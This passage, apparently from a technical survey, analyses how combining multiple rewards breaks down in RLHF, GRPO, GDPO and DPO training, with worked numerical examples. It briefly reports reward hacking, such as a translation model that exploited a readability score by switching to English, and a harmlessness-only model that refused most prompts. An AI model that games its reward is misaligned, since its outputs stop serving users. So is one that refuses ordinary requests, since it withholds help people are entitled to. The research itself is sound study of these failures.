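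Optimisation can also fail when the model has enough capacity. According to *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024), models trained with different weights on log-likelihood objectives can end in similar local optima and behave alike. *ParetoHqD* (2025) reports that MODPO and other weighted-sum methods covered only a limited part of the front in its experiments, and attributes this to linear scalarisation. The convexity argument is a reason to check capacity, the choice of weights and the optimiser before scalarisation. None of these problems is specific to explicit rewards, since multi-objective RLHF and MODPO maximise the same sum.

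Zhong and colleagues also test an alternative, the Tchebycheff function, which improves whichever dimension has the largest weighted shortfall from its ideal value. With suitable weights, it can reach any Pareto-optimal point, even if the attainable set is not convex. They find it more practical with DPO, where the ideal loss is zero, than with RLHF, where nobody knows the highest reward a response could get. But the average loss cannot reach zero when annotators disagree. If 73% of them prefer one answer, the average loss on that pair cannot fall below 0.58, so a dimension with noisy labels can show a large shortfall even when the model has learned it well.

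## Theory: how combining rewards can disturb reinforcement learning

Multi-objective RLHF and the implicit methods have the same ideal policy when they use the same weighted sum, so if reinforcement learning on several rewards gives worse results, the cause must be in the training process. Each update depends on advantages, which the algorithm computes from the scores of a few sampled responses, and these updates can go wrong in several ways. All of them except reward-model error can happen even when every reward is a fixed rule rather than a model trained on human judgements. DPO avoids the problems that come from normalising or clipping advantages, but its objectives can still conflict.

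### Unequal scales

When GRPO normalises a sum of rewards, it divides by the group's standard deviation, which puts the total on a standard scale but doesn't change the rewards' scales relative to each other. Suppose two rewards vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a standard deviation of √(100 + 1), or 10.05. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that in a large group the correlation between such a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. The correlation is therefore 0.995 for the first reward and only 0.10 for the second, so the policy will hardly learn the second.

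A weight of 0.1 on the first reward would restore the balance in this example. In practice, the standard deviations differ between prompts and change during training, so one fixed set of weights cannot always keep the rewards balanced. The problem can also occur without human judgements. In *Two is better than one* (2026), one reward was the model's certainty about its own answers, and the reward with the higher variance dominated the sum.

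Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that the sum behaves as intended if the developer means the weights to apply to the raw rewards. The ideal policy for the sum also favours the reward with the wider range, and MODPO has the same ideal policy, so an explicit margin model with large scores would dominate there too. Rewards learned from comparisons at least share a unit, since a difference of 1 always means that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. But the spread of such a reward reflects how consistently people judge that dimension, not how much it matters. Weighting the DPO losses limits the effect, because each pair's contribution to the gradient is bounded, however large the difference in reward.

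### Lost distinctions

Liu and colleagues consider a group of two responses with two binary rewards, so that each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. A response that satisfies both rewards therefore gets the same push as one that satisfies only one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. Dividing by the number itself would give −1 and 1 in both cases.)

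The same thing would happen with a single reward that could be 0, 1 or 2, because normalization turns any two unequal scores into ±0.71. This removes information about how large a difference is compared with those for other prompts. Within a larger group, totals of 0, 1 and 2 still get three different advantages. Not dividing by the standard deviation also helps in a group of two, where the advantages become ±0.5 and ±1. However, Liu and colleagues counted the distinct sets of advantages in larger groups and found that this change added only a few.

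Adding the rewards removes other distinctions. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to write image captions, using continuous scores from language-model judges for correctness, coverage and style. They proved that, with the other responses held fixed, GRPO's advantage for a response depends only on its total reward. A caption with 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for coverage therefore counts the same as one with 0.5 for each. But a developer who adds the two scores has already decided that these captions are equally good, so any objection to treating them equally applies to the weighted sum, which multi-objective RLHF and MODPO both use.

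DPO has no group to normalise, but its labels also lose the size of a difference. A label marks one answer as better, whether it is slightly better on one dimension or far better on both. If many annotators judge each pair, the share who agree restores the missing information. With one label per pair, the policy can learn it only from similar pairs. MODPO keeps more of this information because its margin contains the actual differences on the other dimensions.

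### Opposed rewards

Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness can move in opposite directions within a group, for example when the more detailed answers to a dangerous question are also the more harmful ones. The variance of the total is then small:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 + r_2) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is −0.95, the total has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.9 = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. For unrelated rewards the standard deviation would be 1.41. A response whose total is 0.1 above the mean gets an advantage of 0.32 instead of 0.07.

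This matters because the scores contain errors, which remain even when the true qualities cancel out. Suppose each score includes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The errors make up 4% of each score's variance, and also 4% of the total's variance if the rewards are uncorrelated. With a correlation of −0.95, they contribute 0.08 of the total's variance of 0.1, or 80%. Dividing by the total's standard deviation of 0.32 then scales up a signal that is mostly error to the same size as the signal from any other prompt.

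Sampling causes a similar problem even with perfect scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient for a prompt, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the variance falls from 2 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the bound rises twentyfold.

The denominator can also be small when the rewards are not opposed. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes training models to write GPU code with a sum of three rewards: 0.4 for code that compiles, 1 for correct results and up to 1.5 for speed. Early in training, most responses in a group scored either 0 or 0.4. Dividing by the small standard deviation turned minor differences into large gradients and made training collapse, which the developers fixed by removing the division.

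Giving a reward a small weight does not offer protection either. If only that reward varies within a group, its weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the normalized advantage and cancels. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added a small reward for each step of an agent's work. Changing that reward's weight tenfold left the largest advantages between about 7 and 9, and training collapsed at every setting.

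There are also arguments for dividing. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved that, with a single right-or-wrong reward, the objective is flatter for prompts with low reward variance, so larger steps are safe there. In their experiments, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion. Their proof assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the sampling noise that the division amplifies. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) also consider it useful for the denominator to respond to correlation, but they replace its covariances with correlations so that rewards with large scales don't dominate. In the example above, both variances are already 1, so their denominator is still 0.32.

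*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes the small denominator. Its formula is equivalent to dividing the centred total by the weighted sum of the rewards' separate standard deviations. In the example, with weights of 1, this sum is 2 whatever the correlation. The numerator is unchanged, so a reward with a large scale still dominates.

This mechanism does not affect DPO. If two answers differ greatly on both dimensions but the differences cancel out, the ideal MODPO policy keeps their relative probabilities close to the reference model's. Individual labels on such a pair may still be noisy, but disagreement between the rewards does not cause the loss to amplify that noise.

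### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the variant of GRPO that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises before adding. For each reward $k$ and each response $j$ in a group, it computes a separate advantage, and then it takes the weighted sum:

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

Finally, GDPO normalises $A^{(j)}$ over the whole training batch so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger. Ichihara and colleagues had earlier proposed the same method without the weights or this last step.

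Every reward now has the same standard deviation. With equal weights, each of two unrelated rewards has a correlation of 0.71 with the combined advantage, even if their original standard deviations were 10 and 1. GDPO also restores the distinction in the two-response example. Before the batch step, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41 because both rewards contribute ±0.71.

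GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues mention three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. They state that GDPO would not, but the separate advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for one reward and the opposite for the other, so with equal weights they also add up to zero. The same happens whenever two rewards have a constant sum within a group, because their normalised advantages are then opposite.

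GDPO's protection against opposed rewards is also incomplete. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) adopted GDPO partly because cancellation between rewards can no longer shrink a shared denominator, which is true within a group. With a correlation of −0.95, the sum of two normalised advantages has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a prompt with such a conflict gets a smaller update than other prompts. But if most prompts in the batch have the same conflict, the batch's standard deviation is also close to 0.32, and dividing by it in the last step enlarges the noise again.

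The main drawback of GDPO appears when a reward hardly varies. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses have the right format and one does not. The mean is 0.9375 and the sample standard deviation is 0.25, so the failure gets an advantage of −3.75 and each success gets 0.25. The penalty for a single failure grows with group size, from −1.5 among 4 responses to −7.9 among 64. If the algorithm calculates the standard deviation by dividing by 16 instead of 15, the penalty among 16 responses is −3.87, which agrees with the general formula in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026).

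Now suppose half of the 16 responses are correct, including the one with the wrong format. Correct answers get 0.97 for correctness and wrong ones −0.97. With equal weights, the correct but badly formatted answer gets 0.97 − 3.75 = −2.78, and a well-formatted wrong answer gets −0.97 + 0.25 = −0.72. The policy learns to avoid this correct answer more strongly than the wrong ones, although both have a total reward of 1 and GRPO would treat them alike. The weight on format would have to be below 0.48 for the correct answer to get the higher value.

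Olaleye and colleagues express this as a general rule. Under simplifying assumptions, GDPO maximises a sum in which each reward's weight is divided by its standard deviation on that prompt. GDPO therefore gives the most weight to a reward that is almost constant, but none to one that is exactly constant. *TRiMS* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which a single success in a group received an excessive advantage and training became unstable. To fix this, it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

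Another remedy is to make one reward conditional on another. Liu and colleagues count an easy reward only if the response reaches a threshold on the harder one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes a weakened correctness signal in failed training runs to separate normalisation, and likewise recommends counting secondary rewards only for correct answers.

Such conditions make the rewards rise and fall together, and this correlation changes how much influence each reward has. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.3, and their normalised advantages have a correlation of 0.9. The combined advantage then has a covariance of 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27 with correctness and 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2 with format, so format has nearly as much influence as correctness. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the correlation before applying the weights. With the weights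 in this example, their correction makes the format weight negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55, and in a mathematics task with two almost identical rewards, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

### Gradient conflict

Even after the advantages are changed, two objectives can require different changes to the same network. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves it fastest. A small step along the gradient $g_2$ of objective 2 changes objective 1 in proportion to the dot product $g_1 \cdot g_2$. Gradient conflict means that this product is negative or, equivalently, that the angle between the gradients is more than 90 degrees.

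The gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ both have length 1, and they conflict because their dot product is −0.6. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), and its dot product with each gradient is 0.4. A step along the sum therefore still improves both objectives, but each more slowly than a step along its own gradient would. If $g_2$ is three times as long, the sum becomes (−0.8, 2.4), and its dot product with $g_1$ is −0.8, so the step makes objective 1 worse. At this angle, that happens once $g_2$ is more than 1.67 times as long as $g_1$, so a difference in scale can make an otherwise tolerable conflict harmful.

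Some methods change the gradients before adding them. A projection called PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2$$

and the same with the indices exchanged. In the example with the longer $g_2$, the projected gradients are (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 2.4). Their sum, (0.64, 2.88), improves both objectives. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, use this rule when the objectives have equal standing. If one objective has priority, they keep its gradient intact and project only the other.

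Fang and colleagues also rebalance gradients that agree in direction but differ in length. When they trained a model with learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, this rebalancing accounted for more of the improvement than the projection did. In that setting, the unequal influence of the two objectives was apparently a bigger problem than conflict between them.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a related rule for the rewards themselves. If a small KL-regularised step raises a combined score $s$, the change in the average of reward $r_m$ is approximately

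$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(r_m(x,y),\, s(x,y)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the covariance is over the policy's current responses. An objective rises if responses with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective, and falls if they tend to do badly. For two rewards with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the covariance of the smaller reward with the sum is $1 + 10\rho$. A correlation below −0.1 is therefore enough to make the smaller reward fall. With equal standard deviations, neither reward falls unless the correlation is exactly −1, and even then both merely stand still.

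The same rule applies to implicit methods. The step that Lu and Jiang analyse multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales. This gives the solution that DPO starts from, with $\eta = 1/\beta$. The ideal MODPO policy will therefore also sacrifice the smaller reward, at least when $\beta$ is large enough for the approximation to hold. Gradients can also conflict without a learned reward model. This happens whenever one network is trained on signals that disagree, including conflicting DPO losses.

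### Cancellation before clipping

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, find another problem in PPO's order of operations. They trained policies for simulated robots and other control tasks, where the gradients of different objectives conflicted in 36% to 53% of steps. Adding the advantages before PPO's clipping removed 60% to 65% of their combined magnitude. They recommend clipping each objective separately before applying the weights.

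Cancellation between advantages is not an error in itself. Suppose a response has an advantage of 2 on helpfulness and −1.8 on harmlessness, each with a weight of 0.5. The weighted advantages sum to 0.1, although their magnitudes sum to 1.9. Without clipping, PPO can add either the advantages or the two gradients, and the result is 0.1 times the same gradient. This small update is correct because the response is almost average overall.

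Because of clipping, it matters whether PPO sums the advantages first or clips each objective separately. With the usual limits, a positive advantage has no effect once the response's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a negative advantage has none once it falls below 0.8 times. Suppose earlier updates on the same batch have raised the ratio to 1.3. The summed advantage is positive, so clipping removes it, and this term does not bring the probability back down. Separate clipping removes only the helpfulness part, and the harmlessness part, with a weighted advantage of −0.9, lowers the probability. At a ratio of 0.7, separate clipping removes the harmlessness part instead, and the helpfulness part raises the probability with a weighted advantage of 1, whereas the summed advantage would contribute only 0.1. Separate clipping therefore moves such a response back towards its old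 probability in both cases.

This benefit appears only when PPO makes several updates on the same samples, because on the first update every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. Olaleye and colleagues used each batch for a single update, so the order would have made no difference in their runs. The mechanism requires only multiple scores and a clipped objective. Standard DPO has no clipping, so the mechanism does not affect it.

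### Errors in several reward models

Reinforcement learning favours responses that a reward model overrates, and with several reward models the policy can gain from the errors of all of them at once. Whether this is worse than with a single model depends on how the true qualities and the errors are related.

Suppose the true quality of responses on one dimension has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, both normally distributed. The error accounts for 0.25 of the total variance of 1.25, or 20%. When a response scores 3 points above average, error therefore accounts for 0.6 of those points on average. If a developer adds a second reward model of the same kind for an unrelated dimension, the variances of the error and the true quality both double, so the error's share remains 20%.

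Errors make up a larger share of the combined reward's variance if the dimensions are opposed. With a correlation of −0.8 between the true qualities, their sum has a variance of only 0.4, while the errors contribute 0.5, which is 56% of the total. The share also rises if the models make the same mistakes, for example because both overrate long answers. If the dimensions are unrelated but the errors are identical, it is 33%. Averaging two models with independent errors on the same dimension lowers it to 11%, so the number of reward models is a poor guide to the risk.

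A score can also be accurate for ordinary responses and still have a loophole. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for translation quality and another for readability. One model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. An English paraphrase of the source sentence scored 0.99 for readability. Separate normalisation prevented the switch to English in their experiment by giving translation quality more influence, but it did not correct the readability score.

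Instead of using several reward models, developers can train a single model on all the judgements together. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that such models frequently did worse than models trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone. They also identified neurons in these models that promote one kind of behaviour and often suppress the other. Separate reward models avoid this interference, which is an argument for training an explicit reward model for each dimension.

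This mechanism requires a learned or otherwise imperfect score, and DPO avoids it only partly. The implicit reward is learned from the same kind of finite, noisy data and also contains errors. Standard DPO does not generate new responses during training and then reinforce the ones it overrates, so it lacks the feedback that can expose the policy to such errors and amplify them in reinforcement learning. Iterative DPO reintroduces that feedback.

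### A constraint weight that moves

The mechanisms so far assume fixed weights. The adjustable penalty on harm in *Safe RLHF* comes from a method called PPO-Lagrangian. With $r$ for the helpfulness reward, $c$ for the cost and a limit of zero on the average cost, the problem in its basic form is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,c(x,y)$$

Training alternates between updating the policy with PPO on $r - \lambda c$ and updating $\lambda$. The developer chooses an acceptable level of harm, and training finds the weight $\lambda$ that achieves it.

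The policy is therefore trained on a reward that keeps changing. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a helpful but harmful one with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a cautious one with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Their combined scores are $3 - \lambda$ and $1 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the harmful response scores higher, 2.1 to 1.9, and at $\lambda = 1.1$ the two scores are swapped. If an algorithm normalises the scores within this pair, as GRPO does, the harmful response's advantage falls from 0.71 to −0.71 and the cautious one's rises from −0.71 to 0.71.

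The weight can also overshoot. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and the policy gives each response half the time, which puts the average cost exactly at the limit. The combined score favours the harmful response, so that response becomes more likely, the cost rises above the limit, and $\lambda$ increases. When $\lambda$ reaches 1, the two scores are equal, but the policy still gives the harmful response too often, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. In a simple model with very small steps and no KL penalty, the policy returns to half and half only when $\lambda$ has reached 1.5. By then the score strongly favours the cautious response, so the cost falls below the limit and $\lambda$ starts to decrease.

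A KL penalty damps these swings in the simple model because it pulls the policy back towards the reference model throughout the cycle. This damping is less certain in real training. Lu and Jiang note that Lagrangian methods can become unstable when the problem is not convex, and a language model's objective is not convex in its parameters. An overshoot can also make the model less helpful to users. As $\lambda$ grows, the objective approaches harmlessness alone, and a model that *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) trained with PPO on the *Safe RLHF* cost model alone refused to answer most prompts.

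Other rules for combining objectives also change the weights. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) point out that the gradient of the Tchebycheff function can jump when a different objective becomes the worst, and they use a smoothed version to train robots.

A weight can move during training without a learned reward model. For example, a developer could limit the length of a response. With a learned cost model, an error in its zero point also shifts the limit that training enforces. DPO and MODPO avoid the cycle by using fixed weights. Sequential preference optimisation starts from a similar constrained problem, but Lou and colleagues set the multiplier $\alpha$ in advance. This keeps the training target fixed, but the loss does not adjust $\alpha$ if the first reward falls below its threshold.

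## Theory: what a single implicit reward cannot represent

An implicit reward gives each response one number. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, a combined reward of 1 could come from scores of 1 and 1, 3 and −1, or −1 and 3, and the policy's probabilities do not show which pair produced it. A developer who trains one policy on a weighted sum therefore has to set the weights before training or adjust them during it, unless the model takes them as an input.

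A policy trained with multi-objective RLHF has the same limit, because it also ends up with one probability per response. But the separate reward models remain after training, so the developer can see which dimension got worse and try new weights without retraining the reward models. Training a separate DPO policy for each dimension preserves the same information. Combining several rewards into one loses it, even when the reward is explicit, as in a single reward model trained on overall verdicts.

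### When the reward model or the policy is too weak

The equivalence of RLHF and DPO assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the policy network can represent the ideal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. It analyses each method with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judges the final policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

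A small example illustrates their results. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 6 and −2, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.35, and $\beta$ is 1. A weak model cannot distinguish B from C, so a weak reward model gives both the same score, and a weak policy keeps their probabilities in the reference model's ratio of 3 to 7.

| Reward model | Policy | General result | RLHF in the example | DPO in the example |
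|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | equal, both ideal | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| strong | weak | RLHF at least as good | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| weak | strong | DPO at least as good | 0.13 | 4.11 |
| weak | weak in the same way | equal | 0.13 | 0.13 |

When only the policy is weak, B and C are in effect one option with an average reward of 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4, so RLHF raises its probability from 50% to 60%. DPO instead averages the choice probabilities, as loss weighting does. The merged option wins only 38% of its comparisons with A, so DPO lowers its probability to 38% and scores below the reference model's 0.20.

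When only the reward model is weak, it makes this mistake and passes it on to the RLHF policy. A strong DPO policy can tell the two responses apart and gives B a probability of 99%.

Online DPO, which collects labels on pairs the current policy has written, does not remove the disadvantage of a weak policy. Shi and colleagues proved that the gap can remain even with a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO close to the RLHF objective. In the example, B and C still appear in the ratio 3 to 7, so DPO reaches the same wrong answer. Online sampling can help when both models are weak in the same way, because the labels then cover the responses the policy writes. If both are weak but one is more expressive, either method can perform better.

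### Why the policy has the harder target

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the weak one. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy picks one token at a time, and the ideal probability of a token depends on everything that could follow it. Write $q^*$ for the amount by which the ideal policy favours a token. For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token $y_t$, it is

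$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\Big(\frac{q^*(s \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $s$ is the next token. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by $e^{q^*/\beta}$ and rescales.

Suppose responses have two tokens, and the reward is 2 if the second token is right and 0 otherwise. After the first token U, the reference model gets the second token right 10% of the time; after V, 50% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, $q^*$ is ln(0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39) = 0.49 for U and ln(0.5 + 0.5 × 7.39) = 1.43 for V. The ideal policy therefore has to favour V even though the first token doesn't affect the reward, while a reward model only has to represent the rule about the second token.

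With several objectives, the token-level target $q^*$ also changes with the weights. Because $q^*$ involves a logarithm and an exponential, its value for a weighted sum of rewards is generally not the weighted sum of its values for the separate rewards. A method such as MODPO therefore has to learn a new target for each set of weights, whereas explicit reward models stay the same.

Although its target is harder, an implicit reward can recognise good answers without first learning to write them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion chance of writing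 a correct answer would rise to at most about 2 in 100,000.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. The implicit reward of a model with 1 billion parameters correctly distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the model could not generate any valid cycles. This is compatible with the argument about $q^*$, because ranking answers correctly is easier than matching the ideal policy. However, DPO trains the policy that will generate the answers, so ranking them well is not enough.

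Razin and colleagues found a different weakness in implicit rewards. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, which is often similar for two answers with the same meaning. An implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens, so training that raises the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. In tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers. When the topic changed to mathematics or code, implicit rewards were comparable or better.

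### How many comparisons each route needs

A harder target can also require more data. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which $d$ features describe the first token but only $k$ of them affect the reward. The ideal policy must also account for what follows the first token, so it depends densely on the features. Ignoring constants, the average squared error in the reward differences after $n$ comparisons is at most $k \log d / n$ for a suitable reward model and at least $d/n$ for DPO, once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$.

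With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, $k \log d$ is about 35, so DPO would need about 29 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. The advantage is smaller at more realistic sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in an effective reward model. At 5%, $k \log d$ is about 345 and the ratio falls to about 3.

The proof also relies on fitting the reward model with a limit on the number of features it may use. Finding the best subset from 1,000 features is generally impractical. For a computationally efficient method, the guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which shrinks more slowly as $n$ grows. With 50 relevant features and a million comparisons, that is 0.019, while the lower bound for DPO is 0.001. The theorem therefore does not prove an advantage for the efficient method, and developers usually train reward models without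 either restriction. It does show that DPO can destroy a simple structure in the reward that a reward model could in principle exploit.

This potential advantage remains when there are several objectives. If each of two rewards depends on $k$ features, their weighted sum depends on at most $2k$ features, whatever the weights.

### Tests on a small model

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward and used it directly in the strong reward condition. For the weak reward condition, they trained only the last block and output layer of a reward model. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks.

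RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward was strong and the policy weak, and worse when the reward was weak and the policy strong. It also did worse when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to an especially weak reward model. These results agree with the theory, but in the strong reward condition RLHF used the true reward, which no developer has for human preferences.

In separate experiments, Shi and colleagues compared how well explicit and implicit rewards learn from limited data. They trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labeled for the better answer in one experiment and the safer answer in the other. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both, particularly with fewer comparisons. They repeated the experiments with three random seeds but never combined the two criteria. The results therefore support using separate explicit reward models, but don't show what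 happens when a policy trains on the sum of their rewards.

### When annotators disagree

Everything so far assumes that one true reward lies behind the labels. If annotators want different things, or weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently in an overall verdict, the dataset mixes several rewards. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of people who judge summaries of different lengths:

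| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat short ones 73% of the time in two groups and 5% of the time in the third, which averages to 50.3%. They beat long summaries just as often, and short and long summaries tie, so DPO ranks medium summaries first. The error in the reward is modest here, since DPO gives medium summaries a reward 0.01 higher than the others when it should be 0.33 lower.

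With enough data, DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives in the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They also estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the first choice for 136.

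No method can reliably recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. Suppose a third of annotators prefer answer A by 4 and the rest prefer B by 1.05. The labels split 50:50, but the average reward is 0.63 higher for A. If A and B are swapped, the labels still split 50:50, but the average reward is 0.63 higher for B. Both populations produce the same data, so collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish them.

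A single explicit reward model has the same problem. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove briefly that it also ranks responses by Borda count if it can assign each response any score. At the minimum loss, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every alternative, so the ranking by score must match the ranking by wins. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, likewise describe the Borda count as implicit in preference learning for both reward models and policies. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that DPO changes the optimisation but keeps the same single-reward statistical model.

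Taking a majority vote on each pair before training can make the problem worse. In the summary example, it turns medium's 50.3% into a clear win over both alternatives.

Shirali and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on Llama-3-8B, with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. After training on anonymous labels, the explicit reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs and DPO's implicit reward on 67.4%. Using labels on which all three groups agreed raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. This gain of 4.3 percentage points for each was much smaller than the 22.2-point gap between the explicit and implicit rewards.

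### What better labels can restore

Separate labels for each dimension solve the problem when the dimensions conflict but people agree within each one, because the developer can learn one reward per dimension and then choose the weights. If people also disagree within a dimension, the developer needs to know which group gave each label.

Shirali and colleagues designed a loss for datasets in which every group labels every pair. It uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote favours one answer over the other are the product of the groups' separate odds, so they depend on the sum of the groups' reward differences. For short against medium summaries, these differences are −1, 3 and −1, which sum to 1. Short summaries therefore have the higher total reward, and 73% of unanimous votes favour them. But the three groups agree on only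 9% of these pairs, so the loss discards the other 91%.

This waste is provably unavoidable when there are more than three groups. Any loss that uses only the labels and the probabilities from the policy and reference model must ignore pairs with disagreement to find the right policy. The theorem does not cover MODPO, whose margin comes from a model trained beforehand. Developers can also train an explicit reward model for each group, average the scores, relabel the pairs and run DPO on the new labels. This uses all the data and needs no reinforcement learning, but it requires training and storing more models.

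Less detailed information can help too. A person asked twice to choose between two answers will often change their mind if everyone is indifferent, but will nearly always repeat their first choice if the population is split between strong opposing views. Shirali and colleagues used pairs of labels from the same person to estimate the extent of disagreement and correct the DPO loss. Halpern and colleagues point to response times as a clue to how strongly someone prefers an answer.

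Few existing datasets contain enough information for such methods. *Whose Gold?* (2026) could not compare groups of annotators on two well-known datasets, because no two people rate the same item in PRISM, and HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores without annotator identities. Online sampling adds new pairs, which changes the alternatives in the Borda count, but anonymous labels on those pairs still do not show who disagrees or how strongly.

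### Very small weights in MODPO

MODPO starts from separate labels, but its loss has a weakness because it divides the margin by $w_k$, the weight on the dimension whose comparisons it trains on. The following calculation comes from the loss, not from an experiment.

Suppose the comparisons are about helpfulness, which has a weight of 0.05, while safety has a weight of 0.95, and one of two answers has a safety reward 2 higher than the other. The margin is 0.95 × 2 / 0.05 = 38 if the annotator found the safer answer more helpful, and −38 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.1$, a label for the safer answer moves the policy towards that answer, with an initial gradient on the log ratio of almost $\beta/w_k = 2$. If the label is for the other answer, the initial gradient is only $\beta/w_k$ times $\sigma(-38)$, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the pair has practically no effect.

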